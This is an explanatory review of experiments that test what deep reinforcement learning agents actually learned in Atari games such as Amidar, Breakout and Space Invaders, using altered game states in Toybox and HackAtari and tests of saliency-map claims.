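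Suau and colleagues did not study Amidar, but the game seems well suited to this kind of habit. The agent fills the segments in the same order every time, and the enemies' positions depend only on time, so the pattern of filled segments indicates both how far the game has progressed and where the enemies are. An agent could learn which way to turn at each stage of the pattern without learning anything about enemies or unfilled segments. Filling one segment out of order would produce a pattern that never occurs in the agent's normal game. The result of the filled-segment test fits this account, but it would also fit others, including a network that is sensitive to any change in the picture. The Toybox experiments that changed how the enemies move give more direct evidence of whether an agent watches them.

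### Attempts to train a more general agent

Witty and colleagues tried three remedies. Each has a counterpart in ordinary machine learning, where researchers keep a network from memorising its data by stopping training early, making the network smaller or giving it more varied data.

To test shorter training, they saved copies of the baseline agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. The earlier copies scored less in the unaltered game but coped better with altered versions. The gain was small, but it shows that training until the score stops rising is not the best way to get an agent that handles change.

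They also trained smaller networks. Halving the size of the fully connected layers, which turn the processed picture into values, helped most across the altered states. Removing one of the three convolutional layers, which process the picture, also helped, particularly when the group moved or removed enemies.

Varied experience helped more than either. One agent began every training game with 30 random actions and another with 50. The agent with 50 beat the baseline in every condition, with nearly twice its reward from human starts and from all five kinds of unreachable state. When the group shifted an enemy, this agent earned almost as much as the one trained on that change. Doubling a very low score still leaves it low, since an agent that keeps a tenth of its reward after a change would then keep only a fifth.

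Random opening actions are moves from the normal start, so they can only lead to reachable states. The agent must have learned something from these extra states that also helped in unreachable ones. According to the habit account, random openings make the same pattern of filled segments occur with the enemies in different places, so the agent can't rely on the pattern to predict where they are.

Later work on simple grid mazes found the same. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that learned from more varied past experience did better from unseen starting positions, including ones in mazes with layouts they had never seen. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) then examined why variety helps and when it stops helping. It used a maze of four rooms joined by doorways. Each agent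 trained on 200 arrangements of doorways, goal and starting position, and was then tested on 200 others with doorways in new positions.

Adding random moves to a DQN's stored experience slightly improved its results on new mazes but made its value estimates less accurate. A DQN learns partly from its own estimate of the next state's value, and that estimate is poor if the agent has rarely played on from there. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore had the agent explore for a random number of steps at the start of each game, discarded that part, and trained only on the agent's own play afterwards. This gave better estimates and better results on new mazes than a method that kept exploring throughout training, even though that method visited more of the possible states. They ran each comparison with 20 training seeds.

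That makes the Amidar result more believable, because the agent with 50 random opening actions also reached varied positions and then mostly followed its own policy, the arrangement that worked best in the four rooms.

### Retraining on new enemy movement

Witty and colleagues also asked whether agents that performed better in altered states had learned to process the picture better. They froze each agent's convolutional layers, changed the enemies' movement rule so that it depended on the track around them, and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps. If the frozen layers extracted useful information, such as the enemies' positions, retraining should produce a good new policy.

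The agents with random openings had done best on the altered boards, but they had no consistent advantage after retraining. Witty and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where networks that generalise well also tend to have features useful for other tasks. They conclude that the two abilities need not go together in reinforcement learning.

The retraining itself could also explain the result. It lasted half as long as the original training, which may have been long enough for agents with worse features to catch up. Random openings may have mainly improved the later layers, which the retraining replaced. Since a change of rules can change the best way to play, an agent that had learned Amidar's original enemies thoroughly would also have no obvious advantage against new ones.

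### Are unreachable states a fair test?

An agent that plays Amidar from the normal start will never meet an unreachable state, so failing there doesn't lower its score. Weltevrede and colleagues make this argument most sharply, though they don't apply it to their own problem. They write that once an agent training for a single task has found the best policy, learning to play well anywhere else is a "wasted effort" that may use up network capacity needed for the states that matter. On this view, Witty and colleagues penalised an agent for not learning something its training gave it no reason to learn.

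Witty and colleagues reply that an outside tester often can't see an agent's training games and so can't know whether it has already practised a given off-policy state, whereas an unreachable state is certain to be new. They also imagine an agent that stores a separate value for every reachable state in a table. With enough exploration, it would pass the repetition and interpolation tests perfectly and fail only the extrapolation test. Yet few people would say that it generalises, because it can't apply what it has learned in one state to any other.

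They add that an agent could pass the test, since agents that receive objects instead of pixels have coped with similar changes to Breakout. They also say that a designer should choose changes the agent might face in use, and give the example of a self-driving car that drives erratically the first time it drives on a newly paved road.

Nobody will deploy an agent on Amidar boards with an extra segment, so the last reply matters less for this game than for a car. But changing the board is a fair test of the kind of claim that Foley and colleagues had in mind, which goes beyond the score in one game. If a researcher says that the agent has learned to avoid enemies and fill segments, a board with one segment already filled is a reasonable test, and an agent that stands still on it has not learned that. Weltevrede and colleagues likewise say that the wasted-effort argument fails when an agent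 will face conditions it did not train on.

The objection limits what the results imply about deep Q-networks in general. The agents in the four-room maze trained on 200 arrangements, so they had some evidence of what can vary, whereas the baseline Amidar agent had a single starting position. Its failure shows what a DQN learns from one fixed opening, and the improvement from 50 random actions suggests that much of the problem came from the training rather than the network.

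The objection does not apply to the human starts. A player could reach all of those positions from the normal start, and a person had survived from each. Yet the baseline agent overestimated how well it would do from them and earned only about half as much as the agent trained with 50 random opening actions.

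## Breakout: launch angles, the last brick and the tunnel

The best-known claim about what an Atari agent has learned concerns Breakout. In 2015 DeepMind published an improved version of its deep Q-network in *Nature*. Google Research's blog post *From Pixels to Actions* praised the agent's far-sighted strategy of digging a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out. Other researchers reported the same behaviour, and in 2018 Foley and colleagues turned the claim into a test that an agent could fail.

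### What observers had seen

The most detailed early account is *Graying the black box* (2016). Zahavy, Baram and Mannor recorded the activity of a trained DQN's last layer over 120,000 game states and mapped the states so that those with similar activity lie close together. They coloured the map by features such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks and whether any column was open.

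On this map the agent's play fell into two stages. It carved a tunnel on the left side of the screen, then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. Once it entered the carving states, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open, and its value estimate rose as the bricks in the tunnel disappeared. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that a different kind of agent switches into a "tunneling mode". Their evidence came from saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output.

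A tunnel lets the ball destroy bricks quickly, and it also protects the player, who can't miss the ball while it is behind the wall. Zahavy and colleagues add that discounting favors the strategy further, since the reward comes sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can hit ten bricks from below, one every 40 decisions, or ten from above, one every 5 decisions. Each brick earns +1, so the undiscounted total is 10 either way. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total is about 2.0 from below and 7.7 from above.

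Two quite different agents could produce this behavior in ordinary play. One detects an opening in the wall and aims for it. The other returns the ball in much the same way every time, so the ball keeps hitting the same part of the wall until a hole appears. Both dig a tunnel on the left, and their value estimates rise as they dig. They would behave differently if someone else chose where the hole was.

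### The requirements and the set-up

Foley and colleagues wrote down what they would expect of an agent that had learned Breakout:

1. It can quickly remove any brick that stands alone.
2. It can return the ball whatever its starting angle.
3. It quickly opens tunnels to the roof.

They then trained two agents on Toybox's Breakout, using the PPO program and default settings from OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of training code. One agent trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86). The other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777 (standard deviation 154). A wall is worth 432 points, so the first agent typically got most of the way through one wall and the second through both.

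Each trial gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. Losing the ball or running out of time counted as a failure, and clearing one wall ended the trial. Because the agents' choices involve some chance, the group ran 30 trials for every altered state.

A Breakout wall has six rows of 18 bricks, 108 in all, and both brick tests examined each brick separately. Tosch and colleagues, who reported two of the tests again in 2019, say the launch angles were five degrees apart.

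| Test | What the researchers changed | Altered states | Trials per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch angle | the direction in which the ball first moves | 72 | 2,160 |
| Lone brick | all bricks removed except one | 108 | 3,240 |
| Tunnel | all bricks in one column removed except one | 108 | 3,240 |

That makes 8,640 trials for each agent and 17,280 for both. If every trial had lasted the full four minutes, the tests would have used about 249 million frames. At the speeds the group measured through Gym, Toybox would need just under ten hours to produce them and ALE about twenty, not counting the time the networks take to choose moves. Most trials must have ended much earlier, but this upper limit shows why speed matters for this kind of testing.

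### Launch angles

Both agents coped well with launch angles that were not in their training. The scores varied a lot between trials, and the best score at an angle was usually far above the average. The agent trained for 50 million steps did much better than the other. Foley and colleagues report that it cleared the whole wall at least once in 30 trials from every starting angle.

The claim can't be quite right, because the same paper reports that neither agent scored anything when the ball started out horizontally. Breakout has no gravity, so a ball launched sideways bounces between the side walls for ever without reaching a brick or the paddle, and no player could score. Two of the 72 states were horizontal launches, so the claim can only hold for the other 70.

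Clearing the wall at least once in 30 trials is a lenient standard for a single angle, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten would meet it 96 per cent of the time. Meeting it at all 70 angles is much harder. An agent with a one-in-ten chance at each angle would do so only about one time in twenty, while an agent with a one-in-five chance would usually do so. The result suggests that the longer-trained agent could clear the wall fairly often from most angles, but does not show that the agent did so reliably.

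The test probably measures mainly the agent's first return. In Breakout, the ball's angle off the paddle depends partly on where it hits, so from the first return onward the agent's own paddle sets the ball's course, and the rest of the trial is close to normal play against a normal wall. The test shows that the agent can reach a ball coming from an unusual direction, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent could deal with such balls throughout a game.

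Even so, the result makes it less likely that the agents got their high scores by memorising a sequence of moves, because a fixed sequence would put the paddle in the wrong place as soon as the ball launched at a new angle.

The longer-trained agent had more trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept the ball in the exact centre of the board and repeatedly hit it with the exact centre of the paddle, so the ball went straight up and down. Foley and colleagues remark that no human would play like this. The agent was not at risk of losing the ball, but it was no longer hitting bricks.

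A ball on such a path would clear the bricks directly above the paddle, then travel through the gap to the ceiling and back. If that happened, the open tunnel didn't help the agent, because the ball never moved sideways behind the wall. Zahavy and colleagues saw a similar problem with their DQN, where the ball often settled into a fixed pattern of bounces that missed the last few bricks.

### The last brick

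A player often has to clear a single remaining brick, for example after losing a ball late in a level. Foley and colleagues reasoned that an agent that understood how the ball moves should remove that brick quickly wherever it was.

The median time to remove a brick ranged from 20 to 400 steps for both agents. If a step is one decision, that is a little over one second to about 27 seconds of play. More training did not change the fastest or slowest times, but the agent trained for 50 million steps removed many more of the bricks quickly. The group had expected some symmetry, with a brick on the left about as hard to hit as its mirror image on the right. They found no obvious pattern and concluded that the agents were not particularly good at aiming at the last brick.

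They offer several possible explanations. An agent may be quicker to hit bricks that were often the last one left during training. It may have memorised a sequence of actions. Or it may have learned only to keep the ball in play, without aiming it, so that the ball hits the last brick only by chance.

The results fit well with the explanation that the agent only keeps the ball in play. It is consistent with the agents' success with unfamiliar launch angles, where keeping the ball in play is enough, and with the vertical loops. It is also consistent with an average score of 777, since a ball that stays in play long enough will hit most of the bricks. It explains less easily why many bricks fell faster after longer training, though more varied returns might have that effect even if the agent does not aim.

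Toybox could have separated these possibilities by comparing the trained agent with a short script that reads the ball's position and keeps the paddle beneath it, with a little random variation so that it does not get stuck. The script does not aim, so if it removed lone bricks about as fast as the agent, there would be no reason to credit the agent with aiming. Without that comparison, or times from human players, it is hard to say whether 400 steps is slow.

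The requirement doesn't settle the question because it doesn't define "quickly" with a number. The only fixed limit was four minutes, or about 3,600 decisions, and a median of 400 is well within it. This is a weakness in an acceptance test, which is supposed to define success in advance. The group's conclusion depends on how the times varied across the wall, which the requirement didn't mention. The group also doesn't explain how it counted trials that ended in a lost ball when calculating the median. If it left them out, a brick that the agent usually failed to hit could still appear to be one it hit quickly.

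The score on the screen may also have affected the results. Zahavy and colleagues found that their DQN's value estimates depended partly on the score's digits, and they suspected that this was why agents of the time did so badly on the second wall, which looks the same as the first except for the score. In normal play, the score is high by the time only one brick is left. Foley and colleagues don't say whether they changed the score when they removed the other 107 bricks. If they left it at zero, the agents saw a screen that never occurs in a real game, and this, rather than poor aim, may explain some of the slow times.

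### The nearly finished tunnel

To test tunnelling, the group left the wall intact except for one column, from which they removed every brick but one. Hitting the remaining brick would open a way through to the ceiling. They repeated this with each of the 108 bricks as the remaining one and measured how long each agent took to remove it. An agent that recognises and uses tunnels should aim for that brick whichever column it is in.

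The agents did not. Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Foley and colleagues found that the agent with less training mostly sent the ball to the right, while the longer-trained agent mostly sent it to the central column. According to Tosch and colleagues, the longer-trained agent cleared one central column very quickly. It was somewhat slower with the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left, and took about the same time for each of the other bricks. When they watched it play, it sent the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like.

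The remark that the other bricks all took about the same time needs some care, because the group coloured its charts by the reciprocal of the median time. On that scale, 17 and 20 steps are further apart than 100 and 400. The fastest bricks stand out in the charts, but large differences among the slow ones would be hard to see.

Foley and colleagues rejected their third requirement outright. Their results do show that these two agents do not always finish an almost complete tunnel quickly wherever it is on the board. But the popular claim was weaker. DeepMind's blog post described a tunnel at one end of the wall, and Zahavy's DQN always dug on the left. An agent that always digs in the same place would match both descriptions and still fail the Toybox test. Foley and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that their agents are "only good at making one specific tunnel".

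So the agents may well have dug tunnels, but the test is evidence against the idea that they would look at the wall and decide where a tunnel would help. The longer-trained agent's habits suggest a simpler explanation. After the launch, it typically positioned the paddle so that the ball went straight up. An agent that often returns the ball straight up from the centre will quickly clear a central column without preferring tunnels, and it will sometimes get caught in a vertical loop. The longer-trained agent also played to one place whatever the bricks looked like. This resembles the behaviour Suau and colleagues describe, in which an agent that always plays the same way stops using information it would need elsewhere.

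### Other reasons an agent might fail the tunnel test

An agent could also be slow in the tunnel test because it cannot hit the brick, even if it has some tendency to try. The lone-brick test can help check this, because the agent has nothing else to hit, so a slow time suggests poor aim or no aim. If an agent removes a certain brick quickly when it stands alone but slowly when it blocks a tunnel, the agent can reach the brick but does not prioritize it. If it is slow in both tests, the tunnel result adds little. The group had the data to compare the two tests brick by brick but did not report the comparison.

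Clipped rewards may also have reduced the incentive to tunnel. A brick is worth 7 points in Breakout's top two rows and 1 point in the bottom two, but clipping makes these rewards equal. A ball behind the wall hits the valuable bricks first. In the earlier example, ten bricks hit from above were worth about four times as much as ten hit from below. With 7 points for each brick hit from above and 1 point for each hit from below, the ratio would have been about 27. Clipping therefore removes much of the advantage of a tunnel, but a clipped agent would still gain from one because the rewards come faster.

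Poor aim makes that gain smaller. The reward from a tunnel comes only after it opens, and with γ at 0.99, a reward 400 decisions away is discounted to less than 2 per cent of its value. An agent that needs that long to hit the last brick has almost no reason to prefer it to the intact bricks on either side, each of which gives +1 immediately, so ignoring the tunnel could be sensible.

In addition, 90 of the 108 test positions cannot occur in normal play, which makes them unreachable states in Witty and colleagues' sense. The ball starts below the wall, so it can remove the bricks at the top of a column only after it has broken through somewhere. If every other column is intact, the last brick left in a column must therefore be the top one, as it is in the other 18 positions. The agents may have played badly in some of the unreachable positions because nothing like them had appeared in training.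 The 18 reachable positions are a fairer test of whether an agent finishes a tunnel it has begun, but they are also harder, because the ball has to travel up a narrow channel five bricks deep.

A more direct test would run the same agent on a normal wall and on a wall with an almost finished tunnel, with the ball and paddle starting in the same state, and count how often the ball hits the tunnel's column. If the agent sends the ball there more often when the tunnel is nearly open, it is responding to the tunnel, even if it aims badly. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the agent play that it does not respond to the tunnel. They may be right, but they reported no such count. The researcher could also check whether the agent's value estimate rises when the tunnel is nearly open. Zahavy's DQN showed such a rise in ordinary play, but there the tunnel always grew as the game went on,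 so it is unclear whether the estimate was following the tunnel or the progress of the game.

### Two agents

All of these results come from two agents trained with PPO, but the claims about tunnelling concerned agents trained with other methods. DeepMind, like Zahavy and colleagues, studied deep Q-networks, and Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent trained with an earlier variant of advantage actor-critic. We can infer little about whether those agents looked for tunnels from a PPO agent that doesn't.

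It is also unclear why one agent favoured the right and the other the centre. One had trained for longer, but agents trained for the same length of time can also develop different habits if they start from different random seeds. Tosch and colleagues could have addressed this in their 2019 paper, because they trained ten PPO agents on Toybox's Breakout, each from a different seed and for 50 million steps, to compare the game with ALE's. They reported the launch-angle and tunnel tests for only one agent. Running the tunnel test on all ten would have taken 32,400 trials, or at most about 18 hours of Toybox's running time at the speed they measured.

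## Amidar's enemies and Space Invaders' shields

In 2019, Tosch and colleagues ran two more case studies, in which they changed the enemies in Amidar and the shields in Space Invaders to see whether a trained agent changed its play. A good player has to take these objects into account.

### Why moving an enemy does nothing

In the original Amidar, you can't test whether an agent avoids enemies by putting one just round the corner from the player, or surrounding the player with several, and seeing whether the agent gets away. The enemies appear to follow a stored table of positions that takes them round fixed loops, and the program reads the next entry wherever the enemy is now.

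Suppose the table puts an enemy at positions 40, 41 and 42 of its loop on three successive frames, and a researcher moves the enemy next to the player during the first frame. On the next frame, the program puts it at position 41, as it would have done anyway. The enemy was beside the player for only one frame, so an agent that acts on every fourth frame may never have seen it there.

An enemy's position therefore matters only if it affects the enemy's next move. Toybox has four movement rules, three of which use the enemy's position.

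| Rule | How the enemy moves | What happens if a researcher moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | reads each position from a stored list | it returns to the list on the next frame |
| "Amidar movement" | crosses the board diagonally, reversing its vertical direction at the top and bottom and its horizontal direction at the sides | it follows a different route from the new place |
| Random | picks a random direction at every junction | it wanders from the new place |
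| Chase | turns at random until it has the player in its line of sight, then heads for them | it may see the player sooner |

The group took its description of "Amidar movement" from Wikipedia, which presents it as the way the enemies behave. In a maze of horizontal and vertical lines, a diagonal course alternates between horizontal and vertical steps. The agent had trained only against enemies that followed the table.

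### Crowding the player

Tosch and colleagues tested a single agent, trained with A2C, under all four rules. They also varied whether the enemies started in their usual places or close to the player, and whether the agent could jump, for a total of 16 combinations.

The enemies' usual starting places are far from the player, so the agent scored easily at first under every rule. Later the enemies closed in and the agent had fewer chances to score.

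The group expected the crowded start to be much harder and was surprised by how well the agent did. The group then found that the agent was using up its jumps at the beginning of the game, and took the jump away. Without the jump, the agent did about as well as before from the usual start, but it died quickly from the crowded start under every rule except the table.

The exception occurs because enemies that follow the table move away from the player after one frame. This "crowded" game was therefore the ordinary game without jumps, which the agent could already play.

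### Had the agent memorised the enemies' paths?

Tosch and colleagues conclude that their agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies "so much as memorize their observed paths". The results are compatible with memorization but don't establish it.

The quick deaths are the most striking result but probably the least informative. Five enemies close to a player who can move only along the lines of a grid may leave no way out. The group doesn't report how any other player fared in this position, so the agent may have survived as long as anyone could. Witty and colleagues dealt with this problem by training a separate agent on each altered setup. A comparison that needs less computation would be a short script that reads the enemies' positions from Toybox and, at each junction, takes the line that leads furthest from them. If the script also died at once, the test would provide no information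 about the agent.

The usual start allows a fairer comparison, especially under "Amidar movement", the rule that makes enemies sweep diagonally. Chasing enemies make the game harder for any player, and nobody can predict enemies that turn at random. Enemies that sweep diagonally don't pursue the player and are as regular as those in the table, so an agent that watches where the enemies are should do nearly as well against them. A large drop under this rule would be good evidence that the agent relied on the old routes, but the group gives the scores only in charts and doesn't discuss this rule separately.

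The jumps complicate the conclusion. If the agent jumped because enemies were close, it had learned at least one way of avoiding them. But it might instead jump at the start of every game. That habit would do no harm from the usual start, where the agent did about as well without jumping, and it would happen to help when enemies crowded the player. Counting the jumps in the first few seconds from both starts, under the same rule, would show whether the agent was responding to enemies or jumping out of habit.

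"Memorising paths" can also mean two things. An agent might have learned where each enemy goes next, so it watches the enemies and expects them to keep to their loops. Or it might have learned its own route round the board, which is safe as long as the enemies keep to their usual timing, and ignore the enemies. Both agents would do well when the enemies follow the table and badly under a new rule. They would differ if a researcher kept the table but moved one enemy further along its loop, as Witty and colleagues did with a deep Q-network. An agent that watched the enemies could adjust, whereas one that followed its own route might walk into the moved enemy. After this change, Witty and colleagues' network earned only about half as much as one trained with varied openings. That result fits the agent that follows its own route better, though their network was a different kind of agent.

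Tests of other agents give some evidence about whether they look at the enemies at all. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, moved Amidar's enemies nearer to and further from the player in Toybox, which barely changed how strongly a saliency map marked them. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the enemies' appearance in the original game using their tool HackAtari, which edits the emulator's memory. One of its options replaces the enemies with pigs.

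Changing how the enemies look should not affect an agent that ignores them. After the change, the score of an agent trained with i-DQN, a recent variant of DQN, fell from 666 to 70, and that of an ordinary DQN agent fell from 867 to 480. A PPO agent's score rose from 1,052 to 1,313. The enemies' pixels clearly affected what the i-DQN agent did, but this does not show that it was avoiding them. The PPO agent may have ignored the enemies or treated a pig as just another enemy.

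### Thirty agents under four rules

The group tested the 16 combinations on one agent, but its conclusion is about agents in general. The group also ran 30 agents on the simplest version of the test, with the usual start and with jumps allowed. Ten were trained with A2C, ten with PPO and ten with ACKTR, a relative of A2C that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each agent started from a different random seed and trained for 50 million steps.

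Tosch and colleagues ranked the 30 agents by score under each rule, to compare training methods as well as single agents. If the same agents lead under every rule, the ordinary score is a fair guide to which agents will cope with a change. If the order changes, part of the ordinary score came from fitting the table. They show the rankings in a chart but don't say in the text which happened.

A stable ranking would not show that the agents had coped, because all their scores could fall sharply without changing the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agents score 900, 600 and 300 against enemies that follow the table, and 90, 60 and 30 against enemies that chase the player. The order is the same, but every agent has lost 90% of its score. To support the claim about memorised paths, the group would need to report how much each agent lost and run the crowded and no-jump tests on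 all 30 agents.

### Taking away the shields

In Space Invaders, Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields, reasoning that an agent that takes cover should spend more time under the remaining one. They did this three times, leaving a different shield each time. For comparison, they also ran the agent for a fixed time with all three shields and with none.

A score gives an incomplete picture of how an agent plays, so they also recorded the cannon's horizontal position and counted the steps the agent spent at each position. The agent did not appear to change its preferred positions in any of the tests.

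The group acknowledged the limits of this experiment. In a note on negative results, it calls its own Space Invaders a "fairly uninteresting game" because a player that chooses at random among the actions Gym offers can do fairly well. Gym leaves out the joystick moves that have no effect in this game, and half of the remaining actions fire the cannon. The agent also behaved the same way regardless of randomness in the aliens' behaviour. Toybox contains only the first level of the game.

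### What unchanged positions can mean

If the chart is right, the agent did not choose where to stand by looking at the shields. It may still have used them in other ways, and several different agents could have produced the same result.

The least interesting possibility is that the agent had no reason to take cover. If random moves do fairly well, bombs are not much of a threat, and training would hardly have rewarded sheltering. The result would then reflect Toybox's version of the game, and we could not infer from it how an agent behaves after training in a game where cover matters.

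Alternatively, the agent may have taken cover, but too rarely for the chart to show it. Suppose a bomb threatens the cannon on one step in twenty, and the agent always responds by moving under the nearest shield. The agent would spend 5 per cent of its time under a single shield, but a little under 2 per cent under each of three. That difference of about 3 percentage points would be easy to miss in a chart of where the agent spends a whole game. The researchers could have looked only at the moments just before a bomb lands, when an agent that uses cover would be under a shield.

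Or the agent may have tended to stay in a spot that a shield happened to protect. It would then stay there after the shield was gone, and bombs would hit it more often. The group plotted the scores for each arrangement but didn't compare them in the text.

The null result would have been more useful if the researchers had also tested a change that should make any competent player change position. For example, they could have removed all the aliens on one side of the screen. To keep scoring, an agent would then have to spend its time on the other side. If the chart of positions had shifted in that test but not in the shield test, the researchers could have concluded with some confidence that the shields didn't matter to the agent. If it had stayed the same in both, the agent probably had fixed habits, which would also explain the result of the shield test.

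### Moving the shields in the original game

Later tests on the original Space Invaders showed a large effect. Delfosse and colleagues used HackAtari to move all three shields one or three pixels to the right on a screen 160 pixels wide. They consider the game about as difficult after this change, which people often fail to notice. The agents had trained on the unaltered game for 200 million frames. M-DQN is another variant of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method whose agent here used a more complex network. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad games.

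| Player | Unaltered | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels | Change at 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 | −89% |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 | −87% |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 | −68% |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 | −28% |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 | −18% |
| Random play | 138 | 118 | 126 | −9% |
| Human volunteers | 238 | not tested | 287 | +21% |

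The drops for DQN and its two variants at three pixels are much too large to be noise. Those for IMPALA and PPO may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges overlap. The volunteers had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes and scored less than twice as much as random play, so their results can't show whether a skilled player would do worse.

Random play also scores poorly here. The trained agents scored 10 to 80 times as much on the unaltered game, which suggests that the problem Tosch and colleagues reported comes from their version, not from Space Invaders itself.

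The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. In the original game, the shields stop the cannon's own shots as well as the aliens' bombs. An agent that had learned to fire from places just clear of a shield's edge, and kept to those places when the shields moved, would start hitting the shields. Its score would collapse, even though a chart of its positions would look exactly like the Toybox agent's. The networks might instead be reacting badly to a slightly unfamiliar picture. Scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but recording the cannon's position, as the Toybox group did, would help.

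HackAtari can also delete the left, middle or right shield, or all of them, so a researcher could now repeat the Toybox test on the original game. Delfosse and colleagues reported scores only for shields that had moved.

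## Testing what saliency maps say about an agent

A falling score shows that a change to the game made an agent play worse, but not which part of the screen the agent was using. To find that out, researchers often draw a saliency map, in which the parts of the screen that most influence the agent are brightest. They have used such maps to argue that agents look for tunnels in Breakout, pick out single aliens in Space Invaders and read the score in Amidar. In 2019 Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test such claims by moving the tunnel and the enemies and changing the score.

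### How researchers compute the maps

The quickest method uses gradients to calculate, for every pixel at once, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to interpret, because a tiny change to one pixel often could not happen in the game.

Their own method blurs the picture. They mix the current screen with a blurred copy of itself inside a small soft-edged patch, feed the result to the network, and compare the outputs with and without the blur:

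S = ½ [(z₁ − z₁′)² + (z₂ − z₂′)² + …]

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the network's raw scores for each action, and the primed versions are the scores after blurring. S is the saliency of the point at the patch's centre. They repeat the calculation at every fifth pixel across and down the screen, and do the same for the value estimate.

A third method paints over a whole object with the background colour and measures how much the value estimates change. A fourth builds an attention mechanism into the network, which gives more weight to some parts of the picture, and displays those weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under saliency maps and 15 under attention mechanisms.

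The formula for S measures the size of a change in the agent's scores but not its direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives "left" a score of 2 and "right" a score of 1. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1 and 2, S is 1 and the agent now prefers to go right. If blurring the paddle changes them to 3 and 0, S is also 1, but the agent prefers left more strongly than before. The ball and the paddle would look equally bright on the map.

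### From a bright patch to a claim

Researchers usually interpret a saliency map alongside the agent's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues described a "tunneling mode" in their Breakout agent after seeing the value network start responding to the far left of the wall within 20 frames and continue for the next 70. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the map marked little except the agent's own paddle, and did not mark the ball. They inferred that the agent relied on a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

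They also checked their method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained agents to copy a strong player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the strong player's next move. For comparison, other agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent played much alike, but the maps showed clearly that only the first kind depended on the hint pixels. Thirty-one students watched a pair of Breakout agents and picked the more robust one. From the video alone, 35.5 per cent picked the agent without useful hints, and 58.1 per cent did so after seeing the maps.

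This is good evidence that a saliency map can show which pixels a network depends on, but weaker evidence for the claims about tunnels and aiming, which are also about what the agent uses those pixels for.

Atrey and colleagues looked at how often anyone had tested such claims. Among 90 papers that cited one of the four kinds of map, they found 11 that used maps to explain an agent's behaviour. They collected 46 claims from these 11 papers, all about Atari games. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. The papers reported further experiments for only 3 of the claims. In one of these experiments, Annasamy and Sycara put an extra pellet beside a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had taken in training. The agent did not collect it and carried on with its usual moves, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised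 its route.

Some of the other claims could hardly be tested. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood something.

They therefore recommend writing every claim in the same form: a certain object is salient, which implies that the agent has learned to represent something, which results in a certain behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, which implies that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to send the ball there. A tester can then look for that behaviour.

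### What a true claim predicts

If the agent recognises tunnels and a researcher moves one, the bright area of the saliency map and the ball should both follow it. If neither does, the agent was responding to something else that accompanied the tunnel in ordinary play, such as its position on the screen.

A change made to test a claim must preserve the feature the claim is about. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as blurring, alters only the picture. A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps that feature, for example by reflecting the Breakout wall so that the tunnel is on the other side. A "fat-hand" change alters the feature as well, usually by accident. For example, moving the player in Amidar to test whether it avoids one enemy would also change its distance from the other four.

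Every test used an agent trained with A2C for 40 million steps. The group made object, blur and gradient saliency maps and measured the average saliency in a box around each object. It chose the three claims by watching the agents play and noting behaviour that looked unusual or interesting, or was already well known.

### Moving the tunnel

The first test used a Breakout position in which the saliency map was bright around a tunnel in the wall. The researchers reflected the wall, then reflected the ball and paddle along with it, and also slid the wall sideways by varying amounts. If the agent had been responding to the tunnel, the bright area should have moved with it.

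The saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel. The brightness around the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. The paddle was originally on the right, so Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, in case their distance from the tunnel mattered. The pattern still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, and that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general.

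The test supports the first conclusion more directly than the second. The researchers measured the saliency map but not where the agent sent the ball, so they tested only part of the claim they had written down. The behavioural evidence comes from the earlier Toybox test of nearly finished tunnels, which used different agents, trained with PPO.

### Changing the score

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Since the game is deterministic, the agent passes through the same scores in the same order every time and could use the score to keep track of where it is in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs. They then calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

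| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, blur maps | Correlation, gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not given |
| random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| held at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| started at 3,000 and reduced by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

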